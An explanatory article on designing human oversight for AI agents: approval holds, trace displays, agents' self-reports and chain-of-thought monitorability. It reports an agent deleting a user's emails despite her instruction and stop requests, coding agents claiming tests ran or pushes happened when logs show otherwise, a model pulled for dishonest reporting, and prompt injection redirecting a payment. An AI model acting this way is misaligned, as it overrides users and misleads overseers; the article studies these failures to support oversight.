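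Singapore's governance framework for agents names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and limits the user has set. Outlier behaviour is a useful addition to the tiers because it depends on the agent's history. For example, software could hold an agent's first attempt to change bank details, even if it has no rules for detecting fraud.

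### From the agent's proposal to the approved action

To make the payment, the agent writes a tool call that names the payee, the account and the amount. The harness checks the call against its rules, which require approval for payments, and stores the call without passing it to the bank. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should check every call at the moment of use, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start and trusting whatever follows. They acknowledge that this idea, known as complete mediation, is well established in computer security.

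Programmers can place the hold at different layers. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for people who build agents on the company's platform, describes three:

- An outside service that the agent uses can request a person's input, and the wait typically lasts minutes.
- The application can hold a task or a single operation, for months or years if necessary.
- Where the model writes program code that calls tools, the platform can stop an individual call inside that code.

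The third option matters because a forty-line script may contain a single payment. Somebody who approves "run this script" could easily miss it.

The person then needs to see the target, its present state, the exact change and the agent's reason. Here, the target is the printing firm's account ending in 0921. The agent entered this account number an hour ago, and the firm's last fourteen payments went to a different account. If the person approves, $4,180 will leave the company's account today. The agent's reason is that the invoice is overdue. The harness should fetch the target and the present state from the accounting system, because the agent could have either one wrong. Without the present state, the prompt would be little more than "Pay the printing firm $4,180?", and a busy manager would probably agree.

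Surapani and colleagues also count provenance, the source of the content that led to the action, as part of a tool call. Here, provenance would show that the new account number came from an outside email. They describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority, and showing approvers the source of the content gives them a chance to notice an injection.

If the manager approves, a separate process makes the payment by sending the stored call to the bank exactly once. The agent has no access to the bank, so it cannot pay by another route or change the amount after approval. The process uses the stored call because a new call written by the agent might differ from the one the manager approved.

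The process also has to check that the situation has not changed during the wait. Chen and colleagues warn that even after a short delay, the state an agent acts on can differ from the state it checked. If the payment waited over a weekend, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand. Cloudflare's sample program for expense claims validates the amount, waits up to seven days for a decision, and then processes the same stored values. Nobody can alter the amount during the wait, but this short example does not check again whether the company still owes the money. A real payment system should, and it should return the request to the manager if anything relevant has changed.

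An approval system also needs a rule for when no one responds. Cloudflare's examples include a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24 hours, and an expired wait counts as a missing approval. If the program went ahead at the deadline instead, reviewers would only have a veto, because any action they didn't reject in time would proceed.

If the manager refuses, the harness reports the refusal to the agent, ideally with the reason, so that the agent can revise its plan. The harness should also record what the manager refused. Otherwise the agent could split the payment in two and resubmit it as if it were new.

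### Why telling the agent to ask is weaker

A user can also tell the agent to ask first. The model reads this instruction as text, along with the emails, files and tool results. The instruction works only if it is still in the model's context and the model interprets it as intended and follows it when writing the tool call. A hold in the harness works even if the instruction is no longer in the context.

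Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, relied on an instruction to make OpenClaw, an open-source agent, wait for her approval before acting on her email. In posts from February 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

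Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software summarises a long conversation to fit within what the model can read at once. Yue says that her instruction was lost in the summary. The agent then set out to trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and told it to stop, with growing urgency, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes.

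The evidence for this is Yue's own posts and screenshots. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a professor telling a conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox", but the agent's own message to Yue mentions hundreds of emails, some of which it had only archived. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably recover the deleted ones.

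Yue's explanation that compaction had removed her instruction is uncertain. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said that it did and that it had violated it, which doesn't fit her explanation. But her question repeated the instruction, so the agent may just have been agreeing with her. The cause makes little difference to the comparison with a hold, since the emails went to the trash whether the model had forgotten the instruction or ignored it.

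The agent then wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. A rule in that file is probably more durable than a line in a long conversation, provided the software loads the file every time. But it is still an instruction, and the model could ignore it as before.

The screenshots show the agent typing commands to a program that controls Gmail, so a prompt attached to a "delete" button would not have caught them. To hold the deletions for approval, the harness would have had to recognise the trash command among many harmless searches. A simpler measure would have been to connect the agent with a credential that can read mail but not move or delete it. The agent could still have lost the instruction, but Gmail would have rejected its trash commands.

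Instructions are still useful where nobody can write a rule in advance. A user can tell an agent not to mention a planned merger to anyone, and no simple filter will catch every sentence that hints at it. For actions that software can detect, such as payments and deletions, relying on an instruction alone is an unnecessary risk.

### Other places to put the decision

Asking for approval before each action shows the person the most detail but also interrupts them the most. Plan approval interrupts them once, at the start. Anthropic, which calls this Plan Mode in Claude Code, says users tend to most want to exercise their judgment on the overall strategy. This is evidence about what users prefer, but they might still catch fewer errors by approving a plan than by approving each action.

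The weakness of plan approval is that an agent often discovers what makes an action risky only after it has started work. The plan "check the invoice, update the supplier's record, pay" looks sensible before anyone has opened the email about the new account. The harness can reduce this problem if the plan is specific enough for software to compare with later calls. For example, it can enforce "pay the printing firm up to $4,200 at the account on file" by stopping the payment to the new account, but it can't do much with "settle the invoice".

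Users don't have to review each action covered by a standing permission, so the permission needs to be worded narrowly. "Always allow payments" would authorise a theft. "Pay this firm at this account, up to $500 a month, until December" leaves little to exploit, and the harness can still check each call against it. Spending limits go further by capping the total loss however badly the agent behaves. They suit frequent small purchases, provided the limit applies to the total as well as to each payment, but they don't prevent non-financial harm such as an embarrassing email.

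For emails, it is often best for the agent to write a draft that a person then reads, edits and sends. This is one of the strongest controls available because the agent doesn't need the ability to send anything. But someone has to handle every message, so a company that answers 2,000 customers a day would save only the time its staff now spend writing.

Delaying an irreversible action gives the user time to cancel it. If the software holds outgoing email for ten minutes, the user can stop a message addressed to the wrong list. But the message still goes out if nobody checks, so a delay protects only people who are likely to notice the mistake in time, and a ten-minute delay is useless overnight. Where the possible harm is large, it is safer to require approval as well.

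Two-person approval takes the most staff time and should be rare. It is more useful when the second person checks something the first did not. For the changed bank details, one employee could telephone the firm while another compares the new number with the letterhead of an older invoice. If both look at the same screen, and the second can see that the first has already agreed, the second approval may add little.

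A company can mix these arrangements within one task. If calendar changes had standing permission, the office manager would make three decisions across the ten actions: one on the bank details (together with a colleague), one on the payment records and one on the payment.

### Carrying on while one action waits

Waiting for approval need not stop the whole task. The harness can return a pending status for the payment, and the agent can continue with any step that would be right whichever way the manager decides, such as checking the other invoices in the queue or drafting a reply for each possible decision. It should not write to the firm that the money is on its way, since that would be false if the manager refused. Updating the cash forecast as if the payment had gone out would be a less obvious mistake, because other people may rely on the forecast before the manager answers.

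To reliably hold one action for approval, such as a payment, while the agent continues with other work, the software needs a record of which steps depend on which. It can treat the task as a set of branches, suspend the one that contains the payment, and let the rest run. When the decision arrives, the suspended branch resumes from where it stopped. Cloudflare's platform can keep a branch waiting for months without keeping the agent running, so a long wait uses little computing power.

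Work on the other branches can make a waiting request out of date. While the payment waits, the agent might find a credit note that reduces the invoice to $3,900. The harness should then withdraw the old request and submit a new one, so that the manager doesn't approve the wrong amount. Requests can also pile up. An agent that keeps working while it waits can produce thirty in a morning, and the manager then has to decide them all at once, with less understanding of what led to each one.

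One subagent may be waiting for approval while another attempts the same action by a different route. Under the Singapore principle, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for coherent oversight across the whole chain. In practice, the same rules and the same record of pending and refused requests have to cover every subagent. If one is waiting for permission to change the bank details, the harness should also hold that change when any other subagent attempts it.

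## What people can see of an agent's work and whether it helps them find errors

A person who can refuse an action still needs to see a reason to refuse it, and finished work often doesn't show one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write small Python programs with a coding agent. One program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It ran, looked complete and passed the supplied checks, although the instructions had warned that those checks covered only the basics. Each participant faced two silent errors like this. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors that the researchers could score. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

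Few participants skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were only generic, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to "check" its code. A test that exposes the refund error has to be more specific, checking that a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the error in 35 cases and misread it in five of them. They spent almost twice as long on the errors they fixed as on those they didn't (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of that time presumably went into the repair.

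These programs were short enough to read in full. In longer tasks, the result may not show the choices that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis, which changes the population that the conclusion describes. The choice may be reasonable, but the final chart looks equally tidy if it is not. Skipped sources and steps outside the agent's scope are just as hard to see. A market report does not list the archives that the agent never opened, and a correct sales figure does not show that the agent used a colleague's password to get it.

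Correcting an error early also takes less work. If the agent drops the records at step 5 of 60, a user who notices at once has to redo one step, while a user who notices at the end may have to redo 56. Twelve experienced users of coding agents described this problem in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026). When an agent went off course, they could let it continue and risk spreading the error, or restart it and lose good work.

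### What each layer of a trace shows

A trace has several layers, and an error hidden in one can be visible in another. In one task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a web-browsing agent has to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family has two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, and plans four visits a year.

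| Layer | What it could show here | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent will look up both kinds of price and compare them | What it will do if a price is missing |
| To-do list | "Find ticket prices" is ticked off | Whether it found the prices or estimated them |
| Tool calls with arguments | It opened the ticket page for one particular date, with the box for state residents unticked | What the page returned |
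| Results | The page's text, with no child's price in it | Which figures the agent went on to use |
| Screenshots | The page as it appeared on the screen | Anything further down, or on pages the agent never opened |
| Summary | The saving, with a short justification | Whatever its author left out |

The to-do list is the quickest layer to read. *DiLLS* (2026) tested a display that marked each of an agent's activities as completed, failed or not started, and nine of its twelve participants found that this helped them decide where to look. The display works well for steps that visibly fail, but marking "Find ticket prices" as completed is less informative, because an agent can complete a step badly.

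Tool calls are stronger evidence because the harness can record them without relying on the agent's description. The unticked residents' box would appear in that record and perhaps nowhere else. But someone has to know that the box matters and find it among dozens of routine clicks.

Summaries are the easiest layer to read, but the developers Yan and colleagues interviewed trusted this layer least. They preferred a record of observable actions to the agent's claims about those actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) argues that the question of whether such claims are true comes before any question about how people read them.

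### Three studies of one agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that shows nearly all of these layers. Users can edit the agent's plan, watch the browser, take control of it and approve consequential actions. Each of the three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, because people who use slow agents tend to do something else in the meantime. Leaving out attempts that hit technical trouble or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got the following wrong:

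- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart:** one of nine attempts. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log said that three items were in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two.
- **Listing all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site:** five of ten attempts. In most of these the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen.
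- **Comparing the aquarium prices:** ten of twelve attempts. In six of them the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study shows that errors can go uncorrected even when people have a detailed trace and several ways to intervene. It had no comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have done better or worse without the trace.

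For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of a finished task. The Flowchart drew the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions, but not the process it followed. For the aquarium task, it might list "prices for both children found" as a requirement and "the family lives outside the state" as an assumption.

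Participants judged three answers with each display, two of which were wrong. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the Flowchart, 52% with the Citation display and 65% with the Specification. They took almost nine minutes per answer with the Specification and six and a half with each of the other two. However, each display had its own tasks, so the Specification may have had errors that were easier to recognise. Each percentage is also based on 23 judgments, so the best and worst displays differ by six judgments.

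The third study tested an improved Specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the full trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with Magentic-UI's ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
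| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. People who found an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display, and individual times had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of about 62 seconds. Dividing 41 by 62 and correcting slightly for the small sample gives 0.65, and the minus sign means less time. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the times follow a bell curve, 0.65 means about three quarters of people using the new display would be faster than the old display's average.

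A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. The interval for the time to find an error includes zero, so the improvement could be due to chance. The study found no meaningful improvement in accuracy, but it was too small to rule one out, since the interval runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero.

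The published averages work out to 13 of the 24 wrong answers caught with either display. The new display's small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary display. People also felt surer about the errors they missed when using the new display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The researchers made the displays by hand and followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong, so a false claim in the trace got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results with the two displays more similar. A study of twelve people can show that a kind of failure happens, and participants' explanations can suggest why, but it can't establish how common the failure is among users or reliably rank one design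 above another.

### Faster look-up in AgentGUI and VibeTrace

Two trace displays from 2026 had better results, but on a different kind of test. AgentGUI shows running agents as workers in a pixel-art office and offers four views of each one's activity: a feed of actions, a timeline of how it spent its time, a terminal view and a detailed debugging log. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about what agents had done in two research tasks, such as which files they had produced. Participants answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 80% with the dashboard supplied with the agent, and took 90 seconds per question instead of 145. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap.

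VibeTrace, the system in Yan and colleagues' paper, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, half of them with the diagram and half with a coding tool's ordinary text log. They got 95% right in 44 seconds with the diagram, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the log. This gain is large and, with twenty people, unlikely to be due to chance.

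Both studies measured how well people find something they have been told to look for. Participants in the AgentGUI quiz were even told where the relevant information was, and anyone asked which step caused a failure can infer that there was one. The person checking the aquarium answer gets no such hint. Making information easier to find helps people who already suspect a problem, but it doesn't lead them to suspect one.

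VibeTrace uses red marks to show actions that the software detects as failed. In one of Yan and colleagues' cases, a user had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page, and the diagram showed three red marks. One was for a web search that had hit a usage limit, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two appeared because the agent lacked permission to write files, so the page was never created. The user still had to work out which marks mattered. If an agent guesses a ticket price, no red mark appears, because no action has failed.

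A visible failure may also make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task whose checks had visibly failed. When a correct task came between the failed task and the silent error, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the finding is tentative.

### Too little detail and too much

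The aquarium agent's estimate was one step among many. Few people will read far enough to find it in a display of every step, and a display that shows only "Compared prices" is easy to read but leaves it out. On average, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants ranked the full trace as the best support for checking an answer but liked it least. Most people probably don't read the full trace. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, interviews with seventeen developers showed that oversight in practice consisted of spot checks and rules of thumb.

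The usual remedy is to group the steps, so that people can scan an overview and open only the parts that look suspicious. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that this could shorten the search considerably. Suppose an agent took 64 steps and one went wrong. A user who reads from the start may have to read all 64, but one who checks the state of the work halfway through, decides which half contains the error, and repeats this within that half needs only six checks.

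The calculation assumes that users can tell, each time they look, whether the work is still sound. This is realistic when an error leaves obvious damage, such as a program that no longer runs. But after the ticket price error, every later state looks normal, so the user would open the wrong half or none. Grouping therefore helps most with errors that are already easy to recognise. For less obvious errors, the overview has to mention the doubtful choice itself, for example "Compared prices (child's price estimated)".

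Different people also need different amounts of detail. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants who were building prototype agents wanted to see in full how the agent would approach a task, but they expected ordinary users to prefer little more than the names of its actions. This was a guess, and people who prefer less detail may still need more. The participants also found the agent's reasoning more useful after a run than during it. A display could therefore show only the current action while the agent works and keep the reasoning for later review.

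Showing people more gives them more work, even when the information is relevant. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that an agent should give an overview with steps that people can check, keep each step traceable, and be selective, because both reading and intervening take effort. The third principle is the hardest to follow, since somebody has to predict which details will matter. A sensible rule would tie the amount of detail to the stakes. For example, the agent's choice between two map websites can stay in the trace, but the assumption that determines which records it deletes should appear on the approval screen.

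### Why a sensible process can mislead

When participants in the second Magentic-UI study accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process catches some errors, such as a missing step, but not mistakes in how the agent carried it out. For example, an agent can follow the right process by visiting the aquarium's website, looking up the prices and subtracting one total from the other, but still use a made-up price. This limitation may be why the Flowchart, which showed the process most clearly, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

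Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of explanations with exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each of them saw eight answers from an AI model, half of them wrong. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers:

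| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning made people more likely to accept correct answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support this better for the one-sided argument than for the full reasoning. People shown both sides accepted more correct answers than people shown only the answer, and they accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group. The summary also improved both rates, but by less. With about 100 wrong answers per group, though, the drop from 54%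 to 47% is about seven judgments.

An agent's judgments may persuade people more than its evidence does. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the AI model was wrong, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments did significantly worse than people who worked without help. When the display left out the judgments, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. A display can therefore show what the agent found without its judgment that everything is in order.

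Drawing attention to assumptions may also help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared exercises meant to make people think harder about an AI-written plan and draft. People missed errors least often with the "Assumptions" exercise and most often with the "WhatIf" exercise. Only these two groups differed reliably, and the effect was small, so the study only modestly supports showing assumptions on the screen.

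### A display for one decision

Suppose a charity asks an agent to "remove the duplicate donors before Friday's mailing". After forty minutes, the agent requests permission to delete 1,312 records. An approval screen based on these findings could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Permanently delete 1,312 of 18,400 donor records from the live database. The latest backup is nine days old. |
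| The user's request | "Remove the duplicate donors before Friday's mailing" |
| Main assumption | Two records with the same surname and postcode belong to the same person |
| Not confirmed | For 214 of the records, no email address or date of birth was available to check this |
| Reason against | Relatives who live together would lose their records and giving history |
| Evidence | Six pairs of records side by side, three of them from the unconfirmed group |
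| Choices | Delete all 1,312; delete only the 1,098 confirmed duplicates; leave the database alone and remove duplicates from Friday's mailing list; refuse |

As with a payment, the harness should take the number of records and the backup date from the database, not from the agent. The user's own words appear beside the action because the two may not match. For example, a user who wants to avoid sending two letters to one house has not necessarily asked the agent to delete anything.

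The screen shows one assumption because the number of deletions depends on it. The agent probably made a dozen others, such as how to treat a missing space in a postcode, and those can stay in the trace. The 214 unconfirmed records need their own line because participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The final Magentic-UI display marked such cases with a yellow question mark instead of a tick.

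Software should pick the six pairs at random within each group, since the agent might pick the most obvious duplicates. Each line should also link to its evidence, so that the approver can open the command that matched the records without searching through forty minutes of work. Sun and colleagues built a tool that organises evidence this way, and in most of their tests it helped reviewers identify consequential choices and find the evidence for them. Those reviewers were AI models, so the benefit for people is less certain.

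The choices go beyond yes and no because some Magentic-UI users wanted to propose an alternative when the system called them back to approve an action. In this example, the manager opens one of the unconfirmed pairs and finds Maria Rossi, who has given £20 a month since 2011, and Marco Rossi, who gave £50 once. The manager knows that Marco is her son. Sending the family two letters on Friday would waste only a stamp, so the manager leaves the database alone and has the agent remove only the 1,098 confirmed duplicates from the mailing list.

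## How far an agent's own account of its work can be trusted

The approval screen for the donor records took its figures from the database because the agent's own figures might have been wrong. Anything the model writes in a trace needs the same caution, including its chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem, before it answers or acts), its commentary and its final report. The model could write "I removed some temporary files" after deleting something else. The harness records which command ran and what came back without relying on the agent's description.

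Harness records have gaps too. A log shows a command but not everything the command did, so one line that runs a script can represent changes to four hundred files. The log also records whatever a tool returns, so if an agent writes and runs a script that prints "all checks passed", those words appear as a result. A subagent's report can also appear beside the output of real tools, although a model wrote it. Monitoring software can miss actions as well. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in 2026 that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaw.

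Some of these problems have technical remedies. For example, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them before an investigation. However, this can't ensure that what the model wrote in them is true.

### Plans, logs and reports in 5,851 coding sessions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measures how far the two kinds of record differ. Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich, of Texas Tech University, used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked on developers' own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of them come from Claude Code. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its last message to the user, which they treated as its report.

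Plans and reports are written in prose, which is hard to compare directly with the commands in a log, so the researchers sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing (including running tests). Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, picked out the steps in each plan and the claims in each report. If a claim named a file or command, fixed rules matched it to the log. The model judged most of the other claims.

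On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. The figure is low largely because reports were short and the method matched each claim to at most one action. The typical report made four claims and the typical session had 59 actions, so a typical report could cover no more than 7% of a typical log. For example, the claim "I renamed the function in all twelve files" would count as mentioning one action and omitting eleven.

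The researchers also gave the language model each report on its own and asked which types of action it implied. Scored against the real logs, these lists had an average F1 of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and both missing and invented items lower the score. Brevity again explains much of the result, since a correct list of four actions out of 59 would score only 0.13.

The length of a report is therefore weak evidence of its honesty or of the quality of the work. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. It would be more useful to know which actions the reports left out. About 3 in every 1,000 actions (1,148 in total) were hard-to-reverse commands, such as recursive deletions, and the study does not report how many of these the agents mentioned.

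Some reports also claimed actions that the log does not contain:

| Claim in the report | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Text searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push to the shared server |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspection of an automated build, but no command that creates a pull request |
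| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push, which support the claim |

To test the language model's judgments, the researchers checked 99 claims by hand. They found a supporting action for 36, while the model accepted 66. The sample came from claims that the rules could not match, and the researchers deliberately spread it across the model's different verdicts, so it does not give an error rate for agents' reports in general. A claim without support in the log may also be true, for instance if the tests ran in an earlier session. The model had classed 35% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure because its judgments agreed so poorly with theirs. The model, Haiku 4.5, is a small one from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. Still, it is not safe to rely on a second model to check a report against the log unless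 somebody has tested that model against human judgments.

### How reports drift back to the plan

The study measures how far agents depart from their plans. It defines divergence as 1 minus the share of planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it and run the tests, but then reads two files, makes the edit and stops. Two of its three planned steps are in the log, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The median divergence was also 0.33 across the 2,646 sessions that had both a plan and a log. On average, agents did not carry out 28% of their planned steps.

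The user needs to know when an agent has abandoned its plan, even though doing so is not a fault in itself. Developers were no more likely to correct the work afterwards when the agent had diverged from its plan than when it had followed it.

To check whether agents report such changes, the researchers calculated a "repair" index, which is the share of the report that fits the plan minus the share that fits the log, again counting steps in order. If the agent in the example reports "I updated the settings and ran the tests", both claims fit the plan but only one fits the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

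The index had a median of exactly zero and was positive in 39% of sessions, so reports do not generally repeat the plan. But it rose steeply with divergence, by an average of 0.08 for each additional 0.1, and this barely changed when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Agents that followed their plan exactly wrote reports closer to the log, while those that departed furthest from it wrote reports closer to the abandoned plan. A user therefore most needs the log when the agent has departed from its plan, but the report may not mention the departure.

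The data do not show that the agents intended to mislead. A model summarising a long session may rely on the plan because it already describes the work neatly. The measure is also coarse because it distinguishes only six types of action. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another counts as having followed its plan. Every session also involved coding, where logs are unusually good.

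Dishonest reports can also be serious enough to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model had got worse in two respects. It pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

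### Whether the chain of thought gives the real reasons

A log can show that the agent never ran the tests, but not why. The agent's chain of thought appears to give its reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. That reasoning is still hard to read directly, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behavior.

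One common test of whether a model accurately reports its reasoning is to ask it an exam question, then ask again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used this kind of test and found that reasoning models don't always mention the hint. Similarly, an agent could choose a hotel because the first web page it opened praised it, then give sensible reasons about location and price without mentioning that page.

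Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* mentions a similar comparison, limited to one kind of hint, that also favoured reasoning models.

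The reasoning a user sees on screen may not be the agent's original text. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, about as long as "Reading the config file before editing." They take this as a sign that the software had stored summaries. Such a summary could leave out a guess, like the aquarium agent's estimate of the child's ticket price.

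An unfaithful chain of thought can still help people catch a harmful action if it includes the incriminating part of the model's reasons, even when the rest is incomplete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In its example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out. Conversely, *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor.

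In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, called monitoring a model's written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. As *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the case, today's models reason in ordinary language, and on sufficiently difficult tasks they need the written steps to reach the answer, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. The opportunity is fragile because developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training, or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

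The argument from difficulty does not cover all high-stakes actions, because some are easy. An agent can delete a customer database with one short command, and a capable model may not need to write out any reasoning to choose that command.

### Why graders should not read the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often also a language model) scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and writes in its chain of thought, "The tests only check the output file, so I'll write the expected output by hand." A grader that can read this will mark the attempt down. Training on that penalty may lead the agent to stop cheating, or to keep cheating without writing about it. If the grader relied on the chain of thought to notice the cheating, the score won't show which change occurred.

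OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before it continues training a frontier model. They cover only reinforcement learning. One of them, The Indian Express reports, is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's reasoning. A grader that sees only the actions and the result will miss some cheating, but training then puts no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasons. The people who monitor the run can then find any admission of cheating in the model's reasoning and fix the task.

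The rule against grading a model's chain of thought is easy to break by accident. OpenAI found that graders had been able to read the chain of thought during some of its recent models' training. Its post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitorability, because models may learn to produce misleading reasoning, but also offers evidence that these accidents did not damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. This is reassuring about those training runs, but it doesn't mean that heavier grading would be harmless.

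Rewarding good reasoning steps as well as good answers might still make models safer, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum accepts that future research could favour this method even if it makes monitoring less effective. The choice would then depend on whether a developer could verify the improvement another way, since the chain of thought would no longer be good evidence of it.

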